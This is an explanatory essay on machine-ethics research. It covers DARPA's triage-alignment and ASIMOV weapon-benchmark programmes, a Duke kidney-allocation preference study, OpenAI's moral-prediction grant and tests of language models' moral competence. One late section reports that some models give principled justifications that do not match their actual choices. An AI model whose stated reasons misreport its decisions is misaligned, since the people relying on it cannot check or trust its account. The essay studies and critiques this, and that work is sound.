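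The Delphi team admitted in a blog post that it had made mistakes and had been surprised by how hard people tried to expose the system's limits. The 2025 paper moves further towards Allen's position. It lists the philosopher Regina Rini among its authors, cites Allen and Wallach's book, and accepts that machine morality needs both examples and principles. Jiang and colleagues still defend starting from examples. They argue that machines have trouble applying abstract rules to complicated situations, and that a large collection of other people's verdicts leaves less room for the researchers' own values. The second reason is only partly convincing, since somebody has to choose whose verdicts to collect. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not avoid such choices, and say that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authority on how people should act.

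They also built a hybrid version that combines Delphi's answers with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the software rewords the situation, splits it into shooting a bear and saving a child, and gets a verdict from Delphi on each piece. It adds the verdicts that Gert's rules imply, keeps as many verdicts as it can without contradiction, and takes a majority vote among them. Delphi's verdict on the whole situation has three times the weight of a rule.

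On provocative questions collected from the public website, the hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's, and on ordinary questions it was 2% lower. The hybrid addresses part of Allen's complaint, and people can trace which rule or verdict produced its answer. But unlike the hybrid Allen once imagined, it doesn't learn from the results of its own actions.

### Matching a machine to a medic

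Delphi gives everyone the same answer, a blend of many people's opinions. Because experts disagree about hard cases, In the Moment aims to build a machine that decides as a particular expert would. DARPA (2022) announced it as a programme for decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as whom to treat first when casualties outnumber medics. Matt Turek, then its manager, pointed out that engineers usually test software against agreed answers, which is impossible here.

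DARPA chose Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the decision software, and CACI International to evaluate it (DARPA, 2023). A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses were to handle policy and bring in ethics advisers.

The researchers describe each medic by a few attributes, meaning tendencies that affect hard choices. They drew an early list of these partly from interviews with triage experts. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) adapts a method from moral psychology in which each scenario tests one attribute and each possible choice counts as high or low on it. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured. An ordinary language model chooses to treat the thief first because his injuries are worse. When instructed to give great weight to moral desert, it chooses the other person,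 on the grounds that they have more "moral merit".

The latest evaluation uses four attributes and comes from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues.

| Attribute | How far the medic… |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | ranks patients by their connection to the medic's own unit |
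| Personal safety | puts their own safety first when in danger |
| Search or stay | looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found |

A medic first responds to a set of scenarios, and the responses are scored on each attribute to set a target for the software. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model then rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple formula, rather than the model, picks the option closest to the target. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 out of 1 for merit focus. If the model rates treating the victim first at 0.9 and treating the attacker first at 0.2, the distances from the target are 0.1 and 0.6, so the formula picks treating the victim first.

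The evaluators then show the medic several sets of decisions without explaining where they came from, and ask which decision-maker the medic would trust. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) uses the term "alignment score" for the similarity between these decisions and the medic's own answers. The researchers test whether medics are more willing to delegate when the score is higher.

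### What the medics chose

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. The software matched people significantly better than a baseline system on all four attributes, and the advantage held when it ran on different language models. The medics chose a system aligned with them over the baseline 85% of the time, which meets the programme's second-phase target of raising this preference from 60% to 85%.

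The effect on trust was much smaller. Alignment and trust correlated at 0.22 when the test involved one attribute and 0.23 when it involved several, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the ratings. The two results are compatible because someone who trusts two systems almost equally still has to pick one. The 85% figure comes from a choice between two machines, so it does not show how many medics would rather delegate to the software than to a colleague. According to I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, Turek had planned to include a human professional's decisions in the comparison, but McVay and colleagues give no result for one.

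They also compared medics' answers with their behaviour in a virtual-reality emergency. The answers predicted the order in which medics treated patients and whom they evacuated, although the slides don't include effect sizes. This is some evidence that answers to written dilemmas can predict what people do, at least in a simulation.

In the Moment comes closer than the Navy's project did to testing Bello's question about which machines people would trust. The medics trusted a machine somewhat more when it varied in the same way they did. But the programme didn't compare that machine with a strict rule-follower or a strict utilitarian, the alternatives Bello had in mind.

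A medic's trust in a system also doesn't show that the system's decisions are right. A medic who favours casualties from her own unit will probably trust a machine that does the same, but a wounded stranger next to them has good reason to object. If an army decided that no medic may use affiliation to rank patients, a system perfectly aligned with this medic would break that rule. DARPA can reply that it chose cases without a right answer, which is fair when two patients have equal injuries, but in the example of the thief one patient needed help more urgently.

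Matching makes more sense when the machine copies the values of the person who will live with the result. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which In the Moment funded, applies the method to choosing health insurance. McVay and colleagues suggest that software could represent a patient's own priorities when doctors plan treatment.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) also tried the method, in trials with medics at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the trials, which tested merit and affiliation, along with how medics weigh the length and quality of a patient's remaining life. Participants learned only afterwards that the other "medic" was an AI. Withholding this separates the effect of shared values from people's feelings about machines, but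 in a real emergency the medic would know, and Malle's experiments suggest that knowing could change how people judge the same decision. Dstl had not yet published results when it described the trials in March 2026.

DARPA (2025) invited small companies to propose other ways of describing decision-makers and predicting trust, so the four attributes in the table are unlikely to be the final list. The second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity and to decisions that no person supervises. Cybersecurity is convenient for researchers because they can easily simulate attacks on a network. It is less clear that a preference between keeping data secret and keeping a system running is a moral attribute in the sense that merit focus is.

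### Measuring the ethics of a weapon

In January 2024 DARPA invited proposals for the *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*. Contractors would build benchmarks, meaning standard tests with numerical scores, and a simulator to run them in. The programme would not build weapons, autonomous systems or algorithms for either.

DARPA argued that people had debated the ethics of autonomous machines since Isaac Asimov's 1942 story without producing anything they could measure and independently check. The Defense Department wanted to use AI quickly, but its 2022 strategy required it to show a commitment to lawful and ethical behaviour. DARPA also had a more commercial reason to develop measures of ethical readiness. It observed that technologies like Bluetooth and wifi had spread after engineers agreed on standards, and hoped these measures would similarly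 bring "wider acceptance of autonomy", which critics of autonomous weapons would not consider a benefit.

The scores are modelled on technology readiness levels, a scale engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how close an invention is to practical use. Contractors were to draft similar levels for each of the department's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They would divide each principle into things a tester can observe. For example, a governable weapon should be able to detect unintended consequences and break off an attack.

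To test software that guides an armed drone looking for a radar station near a village, for example, the benchmark would first rate how ethically difficult the mission is. It would then follow the software's decisions step by step, checking whether the software consulted the list of forbidden targets, estimated the harm to civilians and considered alternatives. The simulator would generate harder versions in which the radio link weakens, the rules of engagement change or enemy soldiers pretend to be civilians. DARPA chose lethal weapons because it considered them the hardest ethical case for an autonomous machine.

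Testers need to see inside the software to follow each step, so DARPA asked for "test ports", where a benchmark can read the information a system used and its intermediate reasoning. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had reached a similar conclusion about verifying a system's intentions. The requirement would be hard to meet for weapons that rely on large neural networks, because engineers can record what happens inside such a network without understanding why it led to a decision.

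DARPA planned two phases of twelve months each and set targets for the benchmarks themselves.

| Measure | DARPA's example | First-phase target | Second-phase target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of scenarios the benchmark can assess accurately | 800 of 1,000 scenarios = 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability: share of similar scenarios that receive the same score | 30 of 50 scenarios = 60% | 68% | 95% |
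| Compactness: how far contractors can reduce the number of inputs | 100 inputs ÷ 40 inputs = 2.5 | None | To be decided |

These measures depend on a correct answer that DARPA does not supply. It defines repeatability in one place as returning the same score and in another as returning the correct score. A benchmark that always gave a reckless weapon the top level would be perfectly repeatable under the first definition. The second definition requires someone to know the correct level already, but In the Moment exists because experts often cannot agree on such questions.

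Small changes can also matter a great deal. If a child walks into the blast zone, as in the missile study by Malle and colleagues, the mission becomes much harder although the scene has barely changed. But if the drone's camera switches from ordinary light to infrared, the score should stay the same. Designing a good benchmark takes moral judgement to tell these two kinds of change apart.

### Seven contracts

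DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager, called the effort "wildly aspirational" and said nobody knew whether it was possible. The announcement mentions different theoretical frameworks, methods of quantification and work on safety, but does not describe each contractor's plan. Some contractors have described their own plans.

CoVar, a small technology company, represents scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts that both people and software can read. According to ContentEngine's *CoVar Awarded DARPA Contract to Define Ethical Standards for Future Autonomous Systems*, the company wants to use these graphs to calculate how ethically challenging a scenario is. A graph of the drone's mission would show the village, its residents and the radar as separate points, joined by facts such as distance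 and ownership. CoVar calls this "a new mathematics of ethics", which seems too grand, since people still have to decide how much each link matters. Duality AI joined in 2025 to supply simulations for the tests.

The American branch of Saab, a Swedish arms company, tests a system by increasing the stress on it in steps. It compares this with adaptive testing, in which an examination becomes harder as a candidate answers correctly. Defence Industry Europe's *Saab and MIT Partner with DARPA on ASIMOV Programme* names the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as its partner. A stepwise test could show when a weapon starts to make bad decisions, which is more useful to a commander than an average score. But it works only if the steps are in the right order, and people may not agree whether a hidden enemy or an unclear instruction makes a mission ethically harder.

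The University of New South Wales (UNSW) is the only university among the seven, and works with Arizona State University. UNSW (2025) describes the contract as military ethics research intended to assess a system's ethical readiness as well as its technical ability. The contract has the same goal as the others.

The remaining contracts went to Kitware, Lockheed Martin, Systems & Technology Research, and the research centre of RTX, the arms company formerly called Raytheon. Kitware, which was already building decision software for In the Moment, now works on both machines and tests. Peggy Wu, a scientist at RTX, told The New Republic that if a machine recognised it could have acted differently, that might be a first step towards something like self-reflection. She added that the number of possibilities to consider quickly becomes too large to compute, a problem that had also arisen on a small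 scale with Winfield's robot.

The awards to arms companies annoyed some of the philosophers who had applied. One compared the news to a headline in the satirical newspaper The Onion, because a company that will make AI weapons had received money to work out their ethics. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on such weapons, said that contractors already decide these ethical questions in practice. The magazine also suggested that DARPA had split the money because its leaders thought the research might fail. The split is weak evidence of such doubt, since DARPA had said in its call for proposals that it expected to make several awards and then drop some contractors or reduce their work.

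In its 2024 budget request, DARPA planned $5 million for ASIMOV, with $22 million to follow in 2025. The planned total of $27 million was more than three times the Navy's award for moral competence. ASIMOV hardly drew on the science that the Navy had paid for. Its values came from doctrine, the laws of war and the five principles, and DARPA gave psychologists no role comparable to theirs in the triage programme.

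### Paying for tests instead of agents

Funding a moral agent produces one machine with one set of values, but a benchmark can be applied to machines that other people build, including weapons with no ethical software. The Pentagon could use it to compare competing products, reject one, or limit a weapon to missions on which it does well, without settling whether a machine can be a moral agent. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that the work would be useful if it showed more definitely whether a computer can capture ethics. Even a benchmark that failed could therefore be informative, whereas a failed ethical governor might show only that one design was poor.

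But someone still has to make the moral decisions. Ronald Arkin had to invent a table of how much civilian harm each military target would justify. A benchmark that scores proportionality needs a similar table or an equivalent, and its values would affect every weapon tested. Mistakes in a benchmark could therefore spread further than mistakes in a single robot. Who writes the test thus matters more than who builds any one machine, and companies that sell weapons have an interest in tests their products can pass. DARPA planned some protection against this, with a government team to check the benchmarks and a separate group to advise on ethics, law and social effects, though the advisers had no veto.

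An arms company that knows the conditions in a benchmark can tune its software to them without making it safer under other conditions. Tests of moral competence in commercial language models have the same problem. The simulator could make such tuning harder by producing scenarios the company has not seen. But officers could not use it to determine what score is good enough, and the call set no minimum that a weapon must reach before the military may use it.

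DARPA treats adherence to the commander's intent as a central part of ASIMOV, but most participants in Moshkina and Arkin's survey thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. A benchmark that rewards obedience in general could penalise a weapon for refusing such an order. DARPA did ask for the harder scenarios in the second phase to include commands that raise dilemmas under the laws of war, so contractors would at least have had to face the conflict.

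### ASIMOV under current Pentagon policy

If the contractors started work when DARPA announced the contracts, the planned 24 months would run until about the end of 2026. DARPA had promised to do the work in public and release the tools. The *ASIMOV* programme page was still online in January 2026, but it listed no benchmark or results and did not show whether the second phase had begun. It is therefore unclear whether the programme got beyond its first year, and no scores have been published.

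The Pentagon's interest in autonomous weapons has grown. In May 2026, Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* described new DARPA projects meant to let a few people direct many more robots. An official told The Cipher Brief that policy on autonomy "absolutely needs updating" because of what adversaries could do and what the US had learned in Iran. He expected the policy to change more often than before while staying consistent with American values.

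In February 2026 the Defense Department rejected the AI company Anthropic's ban on using its products in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch campaigns against such weapons, and its *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The dispute does not settle what will happen to ASIMOV, because the department can refuse a supplier's limits and still want its own tests. It does make those tests more important, because the supplier's limits would no longer be in place if a weapon performed badly.

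A change of policy would also affect what the tests measure, because ASIMOV's contractors started from the department's five principles and its directive on autonomous weapons. If officials relax the directive, a weapon that failed one year could pass the next with the same software.

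## From kidney allocation to company grants

DARPA's triage software uses values drawn from one medic's answers to a set of scenarios. Researchers at Duke University had earlier tried a similar approach to kidney allocation, using ordinary people's choices to determine which patient an algorithm should favour. Private donors helped pay for the kidney study, and OpenAI later gave the group $1 million to predict moral judgements in medicine, law and business.

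### The 2015 grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation in Boston, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind signed it, as did research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk said he agreed with them and pledged $10 million. The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants for the first grants, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

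The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total as $7.1 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000, so Musk's donation covered about five-sixths of the total.

The institute worried that powerful AI systems might have unintended and even disastrous consequences. Machine ethics was only one of many subjects it supported. It recommended $1.5 million for an AI research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, and $180,000 for a project by Wendell Wallach on responsible innovation in autonomous machines. Peter Asaro received a grant to study who should be liable when such machines cause harm, and Heather Roff received one for work on keeping weapons under "meaningful human control".

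Duke's award went to Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who wanted to build a system that could make plausible moral judgements in realistic situations. He argued that most AI systems consider only consequences, whereas people also consider rights, family roles, promises and motives. His team planned to identify the features that matter by reviewing moral philosophy, surveying people and applying machine learning to their answers. They would weigh conflicting features using game theory and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences.

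Conitzer also hoped that people would compare their own judgements with the machine's and discover where they had been biased or had overlooked something. This could work for someone whose bias is unusual. But a system that learns from people's judgements will reproduce any bias most of them share, so the comparison cannot help them notice that bias.

### Which patient gets the kidney?

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade donors. Finding the best set of trades among many pairs is a hard computing problem, and exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms from AI research to solve it. Most exchanges also give some patients or trades extra weight. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human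 Values*, note that a committee often sets these weights in an ad hoc and opaque way. They tested whether the public's moral judgements could determine the weights instead.

The researchers began by asking 100 people online to name four facts about a patient that a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. Age was the most popular, with 80 people for it and 10 against, but the researchers admit that using it as an example in the question probably increased its share. Behaviour that affects health came next, followed by general health. Far fewer people named dependants (18) or a criminal record (9), and most people who mentioned race thought the policy should ignore it. The researchers kept the top three categories.

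They then gave each category two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people saw every pair and chose which patient in it should receive a single kidney.

To turn the choices into scores, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. If patient i has score p_i and patient j has score p_j, the model predicts that the share of people choosing i will be

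p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients, here called Ana, Ben and Cal, and 100 people comparing each pair. If Ana's score is 1, the scores that best fit the choices are 0.57 for Ben and 0.40 for Cal.

| Comparison | People who chose the first patient | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ana or Ben | 63% | 1 / (1 + 0.57) = 64% |
| Ana or Cal | 72% | 1 / (1 + 0.40) = 71% |
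| Ben or Cal | 58% | 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.40) = 59% |

The predictions are slightly off because two adjustable scores cannot match three percentages exactly. The same method gave these results for the eight kinds of patient:

| Age | Drinking | Other health | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
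| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The top patient's score is about four times the next one's, which means the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose her over the next patient. It does not mean people thought her life was worth four times as much, because the survey recorded which patient they chose and not how strongly they felt. If everyone slightly preferred one patient, the gap in scores would be enormous.

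### Breaking ties

The algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of transplants possible, then looks for the set of that size whose patients have the highest total score.

Suppose there are three pairs. In one, the patient has blood type A and the donor type B. In the other two, the patient has type B and the donor type A. The A patient's pair can trade with either of the others but not both, so there will be two transplants either way. Neither B patient drank much, but one is 30 with cancer in remission and the other is 70 and healthy. The younger patient's score is 0.236 and the older patient's is 0.070. The A patient's score adds the same amount to the total for either trade, so the algorithm chooses the younger B patient and the older one has to keep waiting.

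The scores never affect how many people get a kidney. The algorithm would give kidneys to three patients with the lowest score rather than two with the highest, even though the three scores total 0.009 and the two total 2. Freedman and colleagues thought any other rule would go beyond their evidence, since they had never asked anyone to choose between two patients of one kind and three of another.

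In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of each kind of patient. The adapted algorithm matched about the same share overall, but it matched the highest-ranked kind of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. The adapted algorithm's tie-breaking could therefore greatly reduce the chance of a transplant for a 70-year-old with type O blood who used to drink heavily.

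The exact scores hardly mattered. When the researchers kept the order but spaced the scores evenly between 1 and 0.993, the results were almost the same. Counting how often people chose each patient gives the same order, so the Bradley-Terry model was not really necessary here.

Freedman and colleagues call the system a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up design. Programmers fixed the rule that the number of transplants comes first, and survey answers determined the rest. The system is more modest than the machine Conitzer had proposed because it leaves out promises, family roles and motives. The researchers did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They wanted doctors, patients, donors and policymakers to take part first, and they wanted the people making the judgements to have expert advice, for instance on the prognosis for skin cancer in remission.

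The paper acknowledges support from the Future of Life Institute, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the National Science Foundation and Duke. The Templeton charity's funding call on AI and morality excluded technology meant to replace human moral decision-making. The kidney algorithm comes close to doing this because people supply its values, but nobody considers the two patients in a particular tie. But an exchange has to break ties somehow, and without the algorithm, an arbitrary feature of the software may decide.

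A single set of weights also hides disagreement. In the hardest comparisons, nearly half of the participants may have wanted the other patient to have the kidney. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used the Duke group's data to look for a way to handle differing preferences.

### People who change their minds

Each person in the kidney survey judged each pair once, as in most surveys of this kind. This assumes that they would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by giving people 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled. They analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

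When one patient had an obvious claim, people gave the same answer at least 99% of the time. For controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent on all six pairs.

People probably answered inconsistently because they had trouble with close decisions, not because they were careless. In the larger study, they had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual ones. For one pair, these took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. People were most likely to depart from their usual answer when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients about equally.

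Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement arises because each model learned from only 60 answers, since even models of an imaginary person who followed fixed rules agreed only 89% of the time. Even so, a model trained on one session captures surprisingly little that distinguishes that person's moral preferences from a stranger's.

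This limits how well any model can predict an individual. If someone gives their usual answer to a hard question 86% of the time, a model that has learned that answer perfectly will still be wrong 14% of the time. The problem is less serious for the 2020 kidney weights, because random changes of mind would narrow the gaps between patients but rarely reverse a ranking based on more than 8,000 choices. A system fitted to one person, such as DARPA's triage software, can't average out those changes across many people.

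Some researchers had anticipated the difficulty. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave a grant to Owain Evans, who proposed algorithms that could learn the preferences of people who procrastinate, act on impulse and are inconsistent over time.

### OpenAI's million dollars

Duke University's *Making Moral AI* records a research grant from OpenAI that began in July 2022, five months before the company released ChatGPT. eWeek put the amount at $1 million. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg led the research. Sinnott-Armstrong had worked on the kidney study and earlier helped direct the MacArthur Foundation's project on law and neuroscience. According to a Duke press release that eWeek quoted, the researchers would develop algorithms to predict people's moral judgements when morally relevant features conflict in medicine, law and business. The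 group had described such an algorithm as a possible "moral GPS" to help people make better decisions.

A GPS that shows where most drivers go would not always show the best route. To give moral advice, an algorithm would need to predict something better than people's first answers, such as what they would say with more information or time to think. This is a reasonable aim but harder to test, because researchers would first have to find out what people say under those conditions.

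The public knew little about the grant while the work was under way. When TechCrunch asked Sinnott-Armstrong about it in 2024, he said he could not discuss it, according to heise online's *Predicting moral decisions*. The National Science Foundation, by contrast, publishes an abstract for each award, and even DARPA promised to develop ASIMOV in public. Confidentiality is normal in company research, but a company that could put moral predictions into a widely used product has a stronger duty to explain what it is funding than a company that funds battery research.

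According to press reports, the project would run for three years and end in 2025, but Duke's record lists an end date of 30 June 2026. Duke is the better source, and universities often extend grants so that researchers can finish. Heise also reported that the money would fund a professorship, which Duke's record does not support.

The clearest published result is *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025), a larger study of how people's answers change. It acknowledges financial support from OpenAI and Duke without naming the grant, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg both worked on it, so the money very probably came from that grant. The study covers only medicine.

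They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions of kidney comparisons and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Each patient now had eight features, including dependants, violent crimes and years on the waiting list. When pairs were repeated, people changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. The true rate may be higher, since people who return for several sessions and pass every attention check are probably more careful than most.

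Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the choices. They compared people whose answers and apparent decision rules both stayed fairly stable with people for whom both changed. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the changeable people, and tended to get worse for them over time. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on everyone's choices together. Its gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual models for every group.

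Some of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired and taking shortcuts, an AI system should follow their earlier, more careful answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Their choices alone do not show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

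That is good advice, though the reasons people give can be unreliable too. If Jonathan Haidt is right that people often produce justifications after the fact, someone who got tired may sincerely say she came to believe that only waiting time matters. The study also lasted days rather than years and used members of the public, so it provides little evidence about how transplant doctors' views develop.

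The finding complicates the grant's stated aim, because OpenAI paid for algorithms that predict people's moral judgements when relevant features conflict, which is when those judgements are least stable.

### The right answer for the right reasons

While OpenAI was funding the study of people, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues from the company and several universities developed a roadmap for testing language models' moral abilities, which they published in *Nature* in 2026. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, was a co-author. According to his university's UAB Reporter (2026), the argument depends on a distinction between moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable.

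Suppose a language model has to choose which of two patients gets a kidney. It picks the one who would gain 20 years of life over the one who would gain five, and explains that she would benefit more. The answer may be right and the explanation sounds sensible, but the model might have picked her because she came first in the question.

A tester can find out what a model is responding to by changing one detail of the case at a time. If the tester swaps the order of the patients, or says that the kidney arrived on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, the answer should stay the same. If the tester swaps the years of life each patient would gain, the answer should probably change. One correct answer shows almost nothing, but a model that passes many of these checks is responding to the relevant facts.

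Haas and colleagues propose this kind of variation to deal with what they call moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations can affect a judgement and their importance depends on context. For example, people usually disapprove of lying to a spouse, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. The "facsimile problem" is that a model may only imitate moral reasoning in its training data. That data probably includes the trolley problem and decades of commentary on it, so Haas and colleagues want testers to write unfamiliar cases that an imitating model would get wrong. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and unusual family relationships. A model that had only learned how people write about incest might condemn the arrangement even though no incest had occurred.

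They also discuss pluralism, meaning that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. Better question design can't solve this problem, and they suggest that researchers may need an international effort to develop tests for different cultures. Someone would still have to decide which local norms a model should follow and which it should reject.

Haas and colleagues justify the work by calling moral competence "key evidence for the safe deployment of AI systems", because a competent model is more likely to behave well in untested situations. This is plausible, since people who understand why a rule exists usually handle exceptions better. DeepMind also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are safe, so other organisations should run the tests too.

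### What the tests have found

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to how the options were presented. Even replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected the answers. They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral views were unsound, because the results partly reflected how researchers had set out the questions. Newer models may be more consistent, but the finding is a good reason to distrust any study that used a single wording.

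Boerstler's human participants also changed their answers to hard questions when only the order and the day were different, so inconsistency alone doesn't prove that a model lacks moral competence. A fairer test would check which cases the changes occur in. People rarely changed their answers when one patient had an obvious claim to the kidney, so a model that changed its answers on those cases would have a different and more serious problem.

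A second kind of test compares a model's justification with its decision. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 language models using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The lowest stages are based on punishment and self-interest, the middle ones on social approval and law, and the highest two on social contracts and universal principles. People usually reason at the middle stages, but the models overwhelmingly used the language of the highest two, regardless of size or prompt, and did so with "near-robotic" consistency across dilemmas.

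Some of the models also gave justifications that didn't match their choices. A model might write movingly about a patient's right to equal treatment, then give the kidney to someone else because he had a better job. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* calls this "moral ventriloquism" and proposes new pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded argument supports the wrong action. A model that follows its own reasoning should get these right, while one that has only learned to sound thoughtful should often fail.

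The mismatch between the models' stated reasons and their decisions is better evidence against them than their lofty language is. Companies train models to write careful, principled prose, so high-stage language may show only that the training worked. Kohlberg's ranking is also contested, and an appeal to universal principles is not always better than an appeal to what the patient's family needs. But if a model's stated reason does not support its decision, the doctor reading it has no way to check the decision, whatever theory of ethics she prefers. The same is true of people who justify their decisions after the fact, although a hospital can question a colleague over several years, which it cannot do with recently installed software.

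Other researchers score the parts of moral reasoning separately. Seth Lazar, who had held the Templeton charity's grant on moral skill, worked with colleagues in Australia on a review and a test. The review, *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar), covered 69 papers on evaluating models' ethics and found that they paid too much attention to verdicts and too little to reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises most tests for giving the model a scenario in which the morally important facts are already obvious. Its test gives separate scores for noticing the relevant features, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising when information is missing.

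The ability to withhold a decision until more information is available would matter a good deal in the kidney case. Freedman's participants had to choose between patients without knowing how long either would live after the transplant. A competent adviser might have refused to choose until she knew, but the survey did not offer that option. A model trained to predict the survey answers would also learn to choose without that information.

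A scoring scheme like this needs a standard of good reasoning, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that Kilov and colleagues used ethicists as the baseline. The paper proposes measuring structural conditions instead, before anyone decides which values a model should have. This avoids having to choose experts, as the Andersons did for their medical advice program. But a bigoted model could still have an orderly set of values, so a test of structure can rule a model out but can't show that it is good.

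### Do models already reason well?

The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and invites readers to check by giving the best ones any moral problem. Readers who try this may well be impressed, but such a conversation tests performance, and a model can do well in it without responding consistently to the facts that matter. May does not think today's systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

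Engineers train models to predict text, but this doesn't settle what a model has learned to do in order to predict well, which is why the tests are necessary. Some sceptics therefore go too far in the other direction. IBM's *The AI ethics illusion* quotes the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, who says models are not reasoning morally because they predict the most plausible continuation of a text.

Part of the dispute is over the definition of moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Under that definition, a model's answers to questions about kidney allocation could not show that it is morally competent. DeepMind's definition requires only sensitivity to the relevant considerations, which a tester can measure and a hospital would want to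 know about.

People's agreement with a model's moral justifications is a poor substitute for such tests. In *A moral Turing test*, which Google DeepMind lists among its publications, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They guessed correctly more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They had no overall preference for the human justifications, and they favoured the machine's in especially hard moral cases. Yet they agreed less with any justification they believed a machine had written, whoever the real author was, so their agreement can't measure the quality of the reasoning.

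### Published values and values in use

Companies have also begun to write down the values they intend their models to have, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. These documents resemble top-down design, but they don't block forbidden actions as Ronald Arkin's ethical governor did. Each company trains its model towards a written ideal, so the document is evidence of what the company wants but only weak evidence of what the model will do.

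Anthropic has studied the values its Claude models express. According to IBM, its researchers analysed more than 300,000 conversations that called for subjective judgement and identified 3,307 distinct values. Many were practical, such as clarity and professionalism, while others were ethical, such as honesty and preventing harm. Claude usually supported the user's values and often described them in the user's own words. It strongly resisted the user in about 3% of conversations, typically when the user asked for harmful or deceptive material that Anthropic's rules prohibit.

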